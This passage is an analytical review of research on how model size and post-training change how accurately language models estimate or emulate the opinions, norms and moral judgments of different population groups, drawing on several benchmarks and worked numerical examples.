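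Larger models did significantly better than smaller ones on only one of the five tasks. In that task, people chose between options with different rewards, and the original study examined how patience relates to exploration. The simulation researchers conclude that fine-tuning can restore the benefit of size when the original problem is that the population is unusual. But the participants were psychology students in Arizona, a group that is not underrepresented in English-language web text.

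On the other four tasks, size made no significant difference even after fine-tuning. Two control tasks, which had scaled well from the start, did improve with size under the same training, so a shortage of training data can't be the whole explanation. Ziems and colleagues cite a more hopeful general result in their review, that fine-tuning tends to benefit more from a larger model than from more pretraining data, but this result concerns only average performance.

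### When every group improves but the gap widens

Falling error in every country does not mean that the gap between countries is closing. Held and colleagues measure the gap directly with what they call relative scaling laws. They assume that a group's error follows a power law in compute F,

error = α · F^(−β),

where α sets the starting level and β the rate of improvement. Dividing a group's error by that of a reference group gives

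ratio = γ · F^(Δβ),

where γ is the ratio of the two α values and Δβ is the reference group's β minus the other group's. A negative Δβ means that the group is catching up, and a positive one means that it is falling behind in relative terms.

Suppose a reference group starts with an error of 0.23 and improves with β = 0.25, while a second group starts at 0.48 with β = 0.15. (The starting errors are those of India and Myanmar, but the two rates are invented.)

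| Compute, relative to the start | Reference group's error | Second group's error | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 5.2 |

Both groups improve, and the difference in points shrinks by more than half, but the ratio more than doubles. A claim that scale widens or narrows a gap therefore means little unless it specifies the measure. Held and colleagues would say this gap widens, because they prefer ratios, on the grounds that a small difference in a large model's error can correspond to a big difference in how useful the model is. Worst-group scores are in points, so the same change would count as progress on that measure.

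Held and colleagues applied the method to written English from different countries, with American English as the reference and error measured by how well a model predicted the text. Predictions improved with compute for every variety, but at different rates. Across the three training collections, each tenfold increase in compute narrowed the relative gap with American English by 0.3 to 0.5% for Canada, hardly changed it for Singapore, and widened it by 0.5 to 0.9% for Sri Lanka and 0.3 to 0.8% for Nigeria.

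Gaps between academic subjects, by contrast, narrowed as compute grew. In the models trained on DCLM, the humanities went from 21% behind science and mathematics to 12% behind, and the social sciences went from 8% behind to 2%. Scale can therefore narrow gaps in knowledge while widening gaps between varieties of the same language.

As compute grew, predictions improved faster for countries with more English speakers online, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across the ten varieties. The number of speakers did not clearly predict the size of a country's initial gap. An auditor who tested only one small model could therefore miss a group that would fall behind as compute grew.

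However, the paper's example of such a change in order is unreliable. For one training collection, it reports that Singapore starts behind Nigeria and overtakes it at 6 × 10^19 operations. It also reports that Singapore starts within one point of Nigeria and is about three points ahead at 10^20. The paper's lines are too straight for both to be true.

Held and colleagues also varied model size and the amount of training text separately. Increasing size alone changed the gaps in much the same way as increasing compute did. Ziems and colleagues cite this result on varieties of English. Giving a 40-million-parameter model more text improved its performance on all varieties without changing the gaps. A model that small may lack the capacity to learn what is distinctive about Nigerian English, so more text might still change the gaps in a large model.

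The gap also widens slowly. If the steepest Nigerian rate, 0.8% per tenfold increase in compute, continued from 10^20 to 10^26 operations, Nigeria's error relative to America's would grow by only about 5%. Predicting how Nigerians write is a different task from predicting what they think, and opinion gaps could grow faster or close. But a model would learn about opinions in countries like Nigeria from text written there, so the pattern is a reason to measure opinion gaps at several model sizes.

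### Cultural norms in 53 countries and regions

*CultureForest* (2026) tests larger and newer models, but on cultural norms instead of opinions. Each of its 5,378 questions describes an everyday situation in one of 53 countries or regions and is based on three norms, such as whether people may bargain in a business meeting. The norms come from an expert-checked source. At the easy level, the model picks the one suitable behavior from several options. At the medium level, it must judge each option separately and get them all right. At the hard level, it writes a free-form answer, which a small trained model checks against the norms.

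*CultureForest* concludes that larger models score higher on average, but that the gap between the best- and worst-served regions does not shrink. The published scores for three Qwen3.5 models, all of which reason before answering, only partly support this. Each cell gives the average score followed by the gap. Scores run from 0 to 100 at the easy and medium levels and from −100 to 100 at the hard level.

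| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 58.6 / 19.3 | 7.3 / 17.3 | 18.1 / 100.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 94.6 / 20.5 | 50.8 / 50.6 | 49.4 / 78.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 94.8 / 20.5 | 51.4 / 47.3 | 52.8 / 78.2 |

The gap between the highest and lowest regional scores barely changes at the easy level. At the medium level, it almost triples from the 0.8B model to the 27B model, but the 0.8B model fails in nearly every region, which leaves little room for a gap. On free answers, the most realistic task, the gap falls by almost 23 points because the lowest score rises more than the highest, a clear improvement for the worst-served region. The gap does not shrink further from the 27B model to Plus, and it remains very large.

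Mostly the same regions are also hard for all the models. For free answers, the rank correlation between any two models' regional scores ranges from 0.72 to 0.98. A list of regions that one model serves badly might therefore apply to another, even if the size of the gap does not. Some of this correlation may come from the benchmark, since each region has its own questions and some sets may just be harder than others.

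*CultureForest* checked whether each model knew the norms behind a question by asking it to accept the norm and reject its opposite. For the Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, knowing most of the norms made almost no difference to success at the medium level. It made a clear difference for models with 4 billion parameters or more.

Many of the models in group-fairness experiments fall below that size. If the same threshold applies to opinions, a small model could encode how the opinions of Egyptians and Japanese people differ and still fail to use the country name given in the prompt. Group-fair training would then appear to involve a larger trade-off on small models than on larger ones. The threshold comes from one model family on one benchmark, so the exact size may not generalize.

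### Agreement with the average person

Some scaling studies measure how closely a model agrees with people overall. *SimBench*, which combines 20 datasets on human behavior, reports that simulation fidelity rises steadily with the logarithm of model size. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) fits a power law to moral choices and covers a much wider range of model sizes than the controlled opinion experiment.

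The Moral Machine is an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The scenarios vary nine factors, such as the characters' ages, how many there are and whether they are crossing legally. Researchers calculate how much each factor changes the chance that people spare someone, and these nine effects make up a profile. For example, if people spare the young 60% of the time and the elderly 40% of the time, other things being equal, the effect of age is 0.2.

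Takemoto gave up to 10,000 scenarios to each of 75 model configurations, with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and measured the distance between each model's profile and the human profile. The distance was proportional to size^(−0.10), so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer to people. Size alone explained half of the variation in distance. The exponent was similar (−0.12) after Takemoto adjusted for model family, release date and reasoning. The sizes of the closed models are estimates.

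Reasoning before answering also brought models closer to the human profile, mainly the small ones. According to the fitted coefficients, it reduces the distance by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters and by 9% for one with 100 billion. Testing small models without reasoning may therefore make size seem to matter more than it does for models that reason.

The law describes one human profile averaged over all participants, most of whom came from Western countries. Takemoto notes that the trend might differ for particular cultures or regions. It could also reverse for a minority. Suppose the effect of age is 0.6 for 90% of people and zero for the other 10%. The average effect is 0.54, so a model whose age effect rises from zero toward 0.54 gets closer to the average but further from the minority.

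| Model | Effect of age | Distance from the average | Distance from the majority | Distance from the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Large | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The large model scores far better on Takemoto's measure, yet it is two and a half times as far from the minority, which the average doesn't show. An average effect of 0.2 could mean either that everyone leans slightly toward sparing the young, or that 60% always spare the young and 40% always spare the elderly. A model that matched the average would represent the first population quite well and the second badly.

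Takemoto also finds that larger models lie closer to the trend line and so differ less from one another. This could be partly because they give more consistent answers. But if large models are converging on one moral profile, a person whose views differ from the average would gain little by switching to another large model.

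## How post-training changes group opinions at different sizes

The forecast for Myanmar came from base models, which are trained only to predict text. The models people use have also gone through post-training, first on example answers and then usually on preferences. Post-training makes most small models worse at predicting a population's answers and most large ones better. But the large models improve when they describe a population, not when they answer as its members would.

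### Scoring predictions against an even guess

The widest comparison is *SimBench*, which Hu, Baumann and colleagues released in October 2025. It covers 45 models, and those whose size is known have between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. Its 20 datasets include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, personality tests and choices between gambles. Each prompt describes a population, and the model predicts what share of that population chose each option.

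The score compares the model's error with that of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability:

score = 100 · [1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, uniform guess)].

A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question. A uniform guess of 50% is off by 0.20. A model that predicts 62% is off by 0.08 and scores 60. A model that predicts 95% is off by 0.25 and scores −25, even though it correctly predicts that most people answer yes.

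The formula is undefined when people are evenly split, because it divides by the uniform guess's error, which is then zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the uniform guess's average error over the whole dataset, so the uniform guess scores 0 only on average. If its average error is 0.20, it scores 100 on a question that splits people 50–50 and −100 on one that splits them 90–10.

The best score was 40.80, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (November 2026) still cited this as the best result. Today's frontier models are much more capable, so 40.80 is probably a poor guide to what they would score.

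Ten models scored below zero, and nine of them have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Most tests of group-fair training used models in this range, so those tests may have started from models that represented populations less accurately than a uniform guess.

### Where post-training starts to help

*SimBench* includes 13 pairs of a base model and its post-trained version:

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
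|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.7 | 18.6 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.5 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |

Post-training lowered the score of every model with up to 8 billion parameters and raised the score of every model with 14 billion or more. Between those sizes, it raised Gemma-3-12B's score and lowered OLMo-2-13B's. Hu and colleagues put the change at about 10 billion parameters, but they also name OLMo-2-13B as an exception, so a range of 8 to 14 billion is more accurate.

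The log-linear rise with size is clearest in the post-trained Llama models. They score −0.2 at 8 billion parameters, 16.6 at 70 billion and 28.4 at 405 billion, a gain of about five points each time model size doubles. Base models gain much less, and the Llama base model scores lower at 70 billion than at 8 billion.

The trend doesn't hold for every kind of opinion. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), smaller models often did better than larger ones. GPT-4.1, which came third on SimBench, had the lowest overall score of twelve models, while the much smaller GPT-4.1-Nano had the highest score on attitudes.

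The OLMo-2 scores also show what each stage of post-training did:

| Model | Base | After example answers | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

DPO, the method that most group-fair training modifies, lowered the score by 8 points at 7 billion parameters, but raised it by 30 points at 13 billion and by 8.5 at 32 billion. The result at 7 billion agrees with experiments by Yao and colleagues, in which plain DPO moved two models under 3 billion parameters further from the populations they were meant to match. Researchers who test only small models could therefore expect preference optimization to harm a larger model when it wouldn't. The 13B model did so badly after the previous stage that most of the 30-point gain may be recovery from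 that failure.

Which kind of training works better can also depend on model size, so a comparison made only on small models may not hold for larger ones. Centaur and its smaller version, Minitaur, are Llama base models trained on data from psychology experiments. At 8 billion parameters, the model with this specialized training scores 14.5, and the one with ordinary post-training scores −0.2. At 70 billion, the specialized model scores 8.5, and the one with ordinary post-training scores 16.6.

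### Questions on which people disagree

The effect of post-training also depends on how much people agree. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone chooses the same option and 1 when answers are spread evenly over all the options. They grouped questions by entropy and averaged the change in score over the 13 pairs. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points where people nearly all agreed. The gain fell steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.942, and became negative above an entropy of about 0.8. For a yes-or-no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76–24, so post-training lowers the score when the minority is larger than about a quarter.

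The correlation is so close to −1 partly because it is calculated from averages over many questions. In a regression on individual questions, entropy, the dataset and the model together explained only 17% of the variation in error.

The pattern also isn't proof that base models represent disagreement accurately. A model that always gave every answer equal probability would do very well on divided questions and very badly on questions with a consensus, so almost any informative model's gain over it would shrink as questions became more divided. The base models are more informative than that, but the best of them scored only 15.9. Some of their advantage on divided questions may just come from spreading probability across the answers.

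Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to separate two effects of post-training. Post-training lowers the entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11 on average. A one-unit drop in entropy lowers the score by 15.6 points, so the narrower predictions reduce it by 1.74 points. Everything else that changes with post-training adds 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72. Hu and colleagues think the 6.46 points come mainly from better instruction following. But they read the base models' probabilities for each answer letter and asked post-trained models to state percentages, so the 6.46 points also include any effect of this difference in method.

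They attribute the lost entropy to reinforcement learning being "mode-seeking". Pretraining heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to text that people do write, which pushes it to cover every common opinion. But reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the starting model lets it concentrate on one highly rewarded answer and ignore others.

The training objective alone can narrow the answers, though. Suppose the starting model splits 60–40 between two opinions, and the reward favors the first enough to multiply its odds by 7.4. The best model under the penalized objective then splits about 92–8. This result doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a larger model trained on the same rewards would lose as much variety, or more if it came closer to the optimum.

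### When the prompt names a group

Hu and colleagues compared five large post-trained models' scores for a whole population with their scores for named groups on the same questions. Every model scored lower on named groups, by 1.3 points for DeepSeek-V3 up to 4.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. Scores fell most for groups defined by religious practice, by 9.9 points, compared with 5.0 for political groups, 4.5 for income groups, 1.5 for age groups and 1.2 for gender groups. The researchers chose questions on which groups differed most, so the drops are probably smaller on ordinary questions.

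Post-training lowered Qwen2.5's raw error on the benchmark's questions about named groups, so these losses don't mean that it makes large models less accurate on such groups. The TVD fell from 0.314 to 0.270 at 14 billion parameters, from 0.308 to 0.258 at 32 billion and from 0.300 to 0.246 at 72 billion, an improvement that grows slightly with size. A uniform guess has a TVD of 0.362. These figures are averages over all groups, and SimBench does not report a worst-group score.

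### Estimating a group's answers and answering as its members

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, distinguish estimation from emulation. A model estimating opinion might state that 70% of Democrats would say yes, while a model emulating it would answer as a Democrat 100 times and say yes about 70 times. The researchers argue that earlier studies disagreed about how well models represent opinions partly because those studies mixed up the two tasks.

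SimBench's own check supports this. When Hu and colleagues read answer probabilities from post-trained models, as they did for base models, scores fell sharply, often to far below zero. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found a similar gap between two ways of asking models. On an American survey, models' answers diverged from people's by 0.011 to 0.023 when the models stated a distribution and by 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers.

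Grief-Albert and colleagues tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey. The tests covered Americans as a whole and six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes. To test emulation, they collected 100 free-text answers per question from each model. Base models continued an interview in which the participant had already said something like "I am a Democrat", while post-trained models were instructed to answer as such a person. Another model then matched each answer to a survey option. Its matches agreed with a human annotator's 74% of the time, so some of the measured emulation error comes from misclassification.

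The table gives the average TVD over the seven populations. A uniform guess has an error of 0.271.

| Model | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

Estimation follows the SimBench pattern. Error falls with size, and post-training helps the two larger models but not the 7B one. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, had the lowest error, at 0.142.

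Post-training made every model much worse at emulation, and all three post-trained models did worse than a uniform guess. The harm was no smaller in the larger Olmo model, since post-training raised the error by 0.124 at 7 billion parameters and by 0.153 at 32 billion. The base models also did better on a separate test based on answer probabilities, at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

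The errors for individual groups bear most directly on group fairness. These are for estimation:

| Model | All Americans | Average of the six groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 7B, base | 0.235 | 0.285 | 0.365 |
| Olmo-3 7B, post-trained | 0.175 | 0.304 | 0.387 |
| Olmo-3 32B, base | 0.206 | 0.225 | 0.273 |
| Olmo-3 32B, post-trained | 0.170 | 0.188 | 0.216 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.174 |

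At 7 billion parameters, post-training brought the model closer to the opinions of Americans as a whole but increased its average error across groups and its error for the worst-fit group. The error rose most for very conservative Americans, from 0.268 to 0.370. At 32 billion parameters, post-training improved all three measures, so the conflict between fitting the whole population and fitting its groups appeared only in the smaller model.

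This is some of the best available evidence that a trade-off in small models can disappear at larger sizes, but it covers only one model family and 59 questions. The post-trained 32B model also comes from a later release, Olmo 3.1, so it may differ from the smaller models in training as well as size. Nobody trained these models to be fair to groups, so the comparison can't show what trade-offs a worst-group objective would bring.

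Under emulation, however, post-training raised the worst-group error at both sizes, from 0.276 to 0.447 in the 7B model and from 0.299 to 0.475 in the 32B model. A developer who measures group fairness by asking a model for percentages could therefore conclude that a large model serves everyone well, even though its actual answers represent some groups very badly. APPA's distribution task has this weakness because it scores the probabilities a model states.

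### Distances between groups

Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured how far apart the groups' simulated answers were. Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. The ratio of simulated to real differences hardly changed between 7 and 32 billion parameters, rising from 0.66 to 0.70 for the Olmo base models and from 2.01 to 2.06 for the post-trained ones.

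Base models were also better at representing which groups are close to each other. The rank correlation between simulated and real distances was 0.61 to 0.75 for base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained models. Size may have helped here, since the correlation rose from 0.35 in the smaller post-trained Olmo model to 0.59 in the larger one, but it is based on only 15 pairs of groups.

Grief-Albert and colleagues consider the doubling consistent with stereotyping, but a loss of variety in the model's answers could also produce it. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another say yes, a distance of 0.10. A model that always gives each group's majority answer puts them 1.0 apart, even though it represents each group's majority correctly.

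Either way, exaggerated differences between groups are a problem for research that uses simulated people. When all groups get the same answer, the worst-served group's error is at least half the distance between any two groups, so doubling that distance doubles this minimum error. Experiments that use post-trained models to play members of different groups could then report a much larger fairness trade-off than real people would produce.

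### Whether larger models keep more variety

Three pairs of models are too few to establish how the loss of variety changes with size. Research on creative writing covers more models, but its results conflict.

In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) had models continue published short stories one sentence at a time, then compared how surprising the original next sentence and the model's own sentence were to the model. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the original sentence was about 2.2 times as surprising as the model's own for OLMo-2 base models of every size. Post-training raised this ratio by 38% at 7 billion parameters, 13% at 13 billion and 8% at 32 billion, so its narrowing effect was smaller in larger models.

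The effect also shrank with model size in two other families, but by less. In OLMo-3, the increase fell from 50% at 7 billion parameters to 39% at 32 billion. In Gemma-3, it fell from 76% at 4 billion to 53% at 12 billion, then stayed about the same at 27 billion. But the effect of post-training on OLMo-3 grew with size when measured by how strongly the story so far determines the next words at uncertain moments.

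*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani et al., 2026) found the opposite trend. The study had Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion write many stories from the same opening, then measured how much the stories varied in features such as genre, location and the main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger post-trained models wrote less varied ones. Asking for several different stories at once narrowed the gap between base and post-trained models but did not close it.

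The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. A model can produce surprising wording and still generate the same story every time. Springer and colleagues' measure is more relevant to opinions, because keeping a range of opinions depends on repeated answers taking different positions. Sui's result is therefore weak evidence that larger models will keep minority opinions.

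Springer and colleagues think larger models lose more variety because they fit the narrow post-training data more closely. In their experiments, models that fit this data better wrote less varied stories, and so did models trained on more of it. This suggests that changing the training could fix the problem. The researchers labeled documents with their topics and other features during pretraining, then kept post-training from changing how the model chooses those labels. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between post-trained and base models.

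The choice of post-training data can matter as much as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed several versions of Olmo 3 7B through training. One version learned from reasoning examples written by two other models and lost 62% of its variety of meaning at that stage, then another 4% during DPO. A version trained on more varied examples lost 38% before DPO and another 23% during it. Both ended with 34% to 38% of the base model's variety, while models trained by reinforcement learning alone kept 93% on average. Because the first two versions lost different amounts during DPO, comparing the effect of DPO at two model sizes means little unless the earlier training was the same.

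Less variety between answers isn't always a loss for pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) found that post-trained Llama 2 7B gave more uniform answers than its base model, but more often presented both sides in a single answer.

### What unreleased base models leave untested

Frontier models still give a narrower range of answers than people do. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) tested models on predicting individual people's survey answers, personality scores and choices in economic games. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human averages among the leading models, but its predictions had 53% of the human standard deviation. The figure was 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 93% for Centaur-70B.

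Post-training may not be the reason models' answers vary less than people's. Good predictions of individuals' answers should vary less than the real answers, because a person's age, gender or earlier answers explain only part of what they say. If those details explained a quarter of the variance, ideal predictions of the average answer among people who share them would have half the standard deviation of the real answers.

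*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) simulated participants in social science experiments and found that three frontier models distorted the spread of human answers more than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller model. In one experiment, all three gave the same answer every time within each condition. This suggests capability alone doesn't restore variety, but the models also differ in their developers, data and post-training.

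To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers need the same model before and after it, but developers of closed frontier models don't release the earlier version. Grief-Albert and colleagues therefore leave open whether the contrast between estimation and emulation persists in frontier models. Outsiders can measure how well a closed model estimates each group's opinions and how well it answers as a member of that group, but they can't tell whether a poor result for, say, very conservative Americans comes from what the model failed to learn in pretraining or what post-training removed.

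A model that never learned a group's opinions needs more data about that group, while one that lost them during post-training needs different post-training. Researchers could extend the comparison to larger open models whose base versions are public, such as Llama-3.1-405B. Developers of closed models could run the same survey before and after post-training and publish the error for each group without releasing the base model.

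## Asking the newest commercial models to answer as members of a group

Researchers can ask a model to answer as a member of a group and compare its answers with a survey of that group. The comparison shows whether naming the group changes the answers, and whether the change is in the right direction and of the right size. Suppose 60% of older people and 40% of younger people support a policy. If the model answers in favor 50% of the time for both groups, naming the group has made no difference. If it answers in favor 30% of the time as an older person and 70% as a younger person, its answers have changed in the wrong direction. If those figures are 95% and 5%, the direction is right, but the difference between the groups is 90 points instead of 20.

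### The steerability index

In 2024, larger models seemed easier to steer by prompt. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, tested six open models with about 4 to 14 billion parameters on 32 traits, such as agreeableness and political liberalism. They gave each model one or more principles to follow, for example that treating people kindly is important, and then asked whether it would say other statements related to the same trait.

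A model's profile on a trait, p, is an estimate of how often its answers show that trait. The steerability index for the positive direction is

γ₊ = [W(p, p₊) − W(p_k, p₊)] / W(p₊, p₋),

where p_k is the profile after k statements, p₊ and p₋ are the profiles of a model that always or never shows the trait, and W is the Wasserstein distance. The index for the negative direction measures progress toward p₋ in the same way. Roughly, the index is the change in the share of answers that show the trait. A model that goes from 70% to 90% scores about 0.2 in the positive direction, and one that goes from 70% to 20% scores about 0.5 in the negative direction.

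The comparison by size depends on two pairs of models. With one statement in the prompt, the average positive index rose from 0.05 for IBM's Granite 7B to 0.12 for Granite 13B, and from 0.10 for the smaller of Microsoft's two Phi-3 models to 0.23 for the larger. The negative index hardly differed between the Granite models (0.16 and 0.15). Meta's Llama-3-8B is smaller than Granite 13B but moved further in both directions (0.22 positive and 0.56 negative), so the model family mattered at least as much as size.

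Models also moved more easily away from a trait than toward it, mainly because of where they started. Averaged over the 32 traits, Llama-3-8B's answers show the trait about 75% of the time without steering, which leaves room for a rise of 0.25 or a fall of 0.75. Its average shifts of 0.22 upward and 0.56 downward were most of what was possible, though this comparison is rough because the shifts cover only some of the traits. The index divides by the full range and not by the remaining room, so a low score can mean either that a model is hard to steer or that it already shows the trait.

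### Larger models move further

Later research on model families whose sizes are public supports the link between size and movement. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer a political quiz as 200,000 synthetic personas and plotted the results on a map with an economic and a social axis. Models with at least 70 billion parameters covered more of the map than models with 7 or 8 billion. In the Qwen2.5 family, coverage rose from 14% to 37%.

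*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found a similar pattern across four sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Larger models gave more distinct answers for different political personas, and only they made good use of longer persona descriptions. This resembles the *CultureForest* result that small Qwen3.5 models could recognize a cultural norm but still fail to apply it.

Commercial models' answers also change a great deal with the persona they are given. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec et al., 2026) tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2, on 70 political statements under 12 personas of varying intensity. Persona explained 88% of the variation in economic positions and 93% in social ones, while model explained less than 3%. The persona figures are high partly because the researchers chose personas from across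 the political spectrum. But if some models had refused to play the personas, differences between models would have explained more of the variation.

The starting point matters here too. Six of the seven models started on the left, so they had more room to move right. The most extreme right-wing persona moved models 52 points on average, compared with 38 for the most extreme left-wing one, but they ended 11 points from the right-wing extreme and only 8 from the left-wing one. The larger shift therefore doesn't show that models are easier to push to the right. More extreme personas also did not always move models further. Five models gave less left-wing economic answers under the most extreme left-wing persona than under a milder version.

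Bućan and colleagues couldn't test whether model size had an effect because most of the developers don't publish their models' sizes. They also didn't compare the personas with real people. A model that reaches the far left of the map when told to be a revolutionary has followed its instructions, but this is little evidence of how well it would represent ordinary left-wing voters.

### 640 simulated Koreans and two national surveys

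Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, compared simulated people with real ones. They used 640 profiles of fictional Koreans, four for each combination of sex, age group, education and region, each with a short life story. Six models answered as each person on eight policy questions, four about the environment and four about the country's low birth rate. Each question offered two plainly worded positions and no neutral option. This tests emulation, at which Grief-Albert and colleagues found post-trained models much weaker than at estimation.

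The human benchmark came from national surveys of 3,008 and 2,800 people. Respondents had mostly ranked options from longer lists, and the researchers converted these rankings into the share of people favoring one position over the other. For pairs of groups, such as men and women, they then checked whether the group that favored a position more in the survey also favored it more in the simulation. They made 110 such comparisons, and any not counted in a row below are ties.

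| Model | Average gap from the survey, in points | Directions matched | Directions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 31 | 49 | 51 |
| GPT-6-luna | 31 | 34 | 64 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30 | 29 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 23 | 47 | 61 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25 | 51 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 25 | 47 | 44 |

No model got the direction right in a majority of the comparisons. Even a perfect simulation would miss some, because only 39 of the survey's differences were larger than 5 points and sampling error could have reversed some of the smaller ones. But GPT-6-sol did no better on the 39 larger differences, matching the direction of 14 and reversing 19.

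GPT-6-sol got the direction of the education gap wrong. In the survey, 87% of people with a middle-school education or less put environmental protection ahead of economic growth, compared with 68% of people with graduate degrees. When GPT-6-sol answered as members of these groups, the figures were 86% and 98%. Its answers followed the stereotype that more educated people care more about the environment, which was wrong for this population.

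The average gaps are also worse than they look. Opinion on most of these questions was fairly evenly divided, so choosing at random would have missed the survey by only about 9 points on average. All six models did much worse because they gave nearly unanimous answers. For example, 98% of GPT-6-sol's personas chose one of the two housing policies, while survey respondents split 53–47.

A mismatch between the two question formats could explain some of the error, so the researchers also gave GPT-6-sol the original questionnaire. Its average gap was still 31 points. With this format, they could also compare people within the same demographic group. On three questions, two real respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 4–8% of the time. Two GPT-6-sol personas did so 46–47% of the time, and two GPT-4.1-mini personas did so 51–93% of the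 time.

The newer model therefore produced more variety than the older one, though still far too little. GPT-6-sol also matched more directions than GPT-4.1-mini (49 against 29), but this was no better than chance, and GPT-6-luna, from the same generation, matched just 34. GPT-6-sol's average gap was no smaller than GPT-4.1-mini's, and on five American questions it was larger (33 points against 28). Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen 3.8 Flash, which had the smallest gaps after DeepSeek, are the lighter models in their developers' ranges.

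The profiles did change GPT-6-sol's answers. Its average gap was 41 points without any persona, 30 with sex, age, education and region, and 31 when the life stories were added. On one question, about which climate technology to support first, the share choosing renewable energy was 100% with no persona, 76% with demographics and 12% with the full profile. The survey figure was 51%, so adding the life stories moved the share from 25 points too high to 39 points too low.

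### When the profile includes a political party

Models got the direction of differences between groups right far more often when the personas included the party a person supported. Jang and colleagues built a second set of personas from the records of 498 respondents in a 2017 South Korean consultation on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Each persona included the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The table covers the 21 comparisons in which the real groups differed by more than 5 points.

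| Model | Directions matched, out of 21 | Average error for a group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 21 | 10 |
| GPT-6-luna | 21 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 17 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 17 | 32 |

Here both GPT-6 models did better than GPT-4.1-mini on direction and amount. Party membership probably explains much of the improvement over the eight policy questions, but the topic had also been in the news for years. When the researchers gave the reactors an invented name and removed the date, the share of GPT-6-luna's personas in favor of resuming construction fell from 70% to 43%, compared with a real figure of 57%. The model's answers evidently depended on what it had learned about this dispute, and that knowledge would not help with a new issue.

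Qwen 3.8 Flash ordered the groups correctly in 17 of 21 comparisons, but 89% of its personas favored resuming construction, so its estimate of support was far off for almost every group.

Stronger models can predict the direction of group differences well when given a few examples. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 had examples in the prompt and got the direction right 83% and 81% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model that used only demographics. The average TVD from the survey answers was about 0.06 for both Claude models. These results are much better than the Korean one, but the models, populations, questions and prompts all differed, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from capability.

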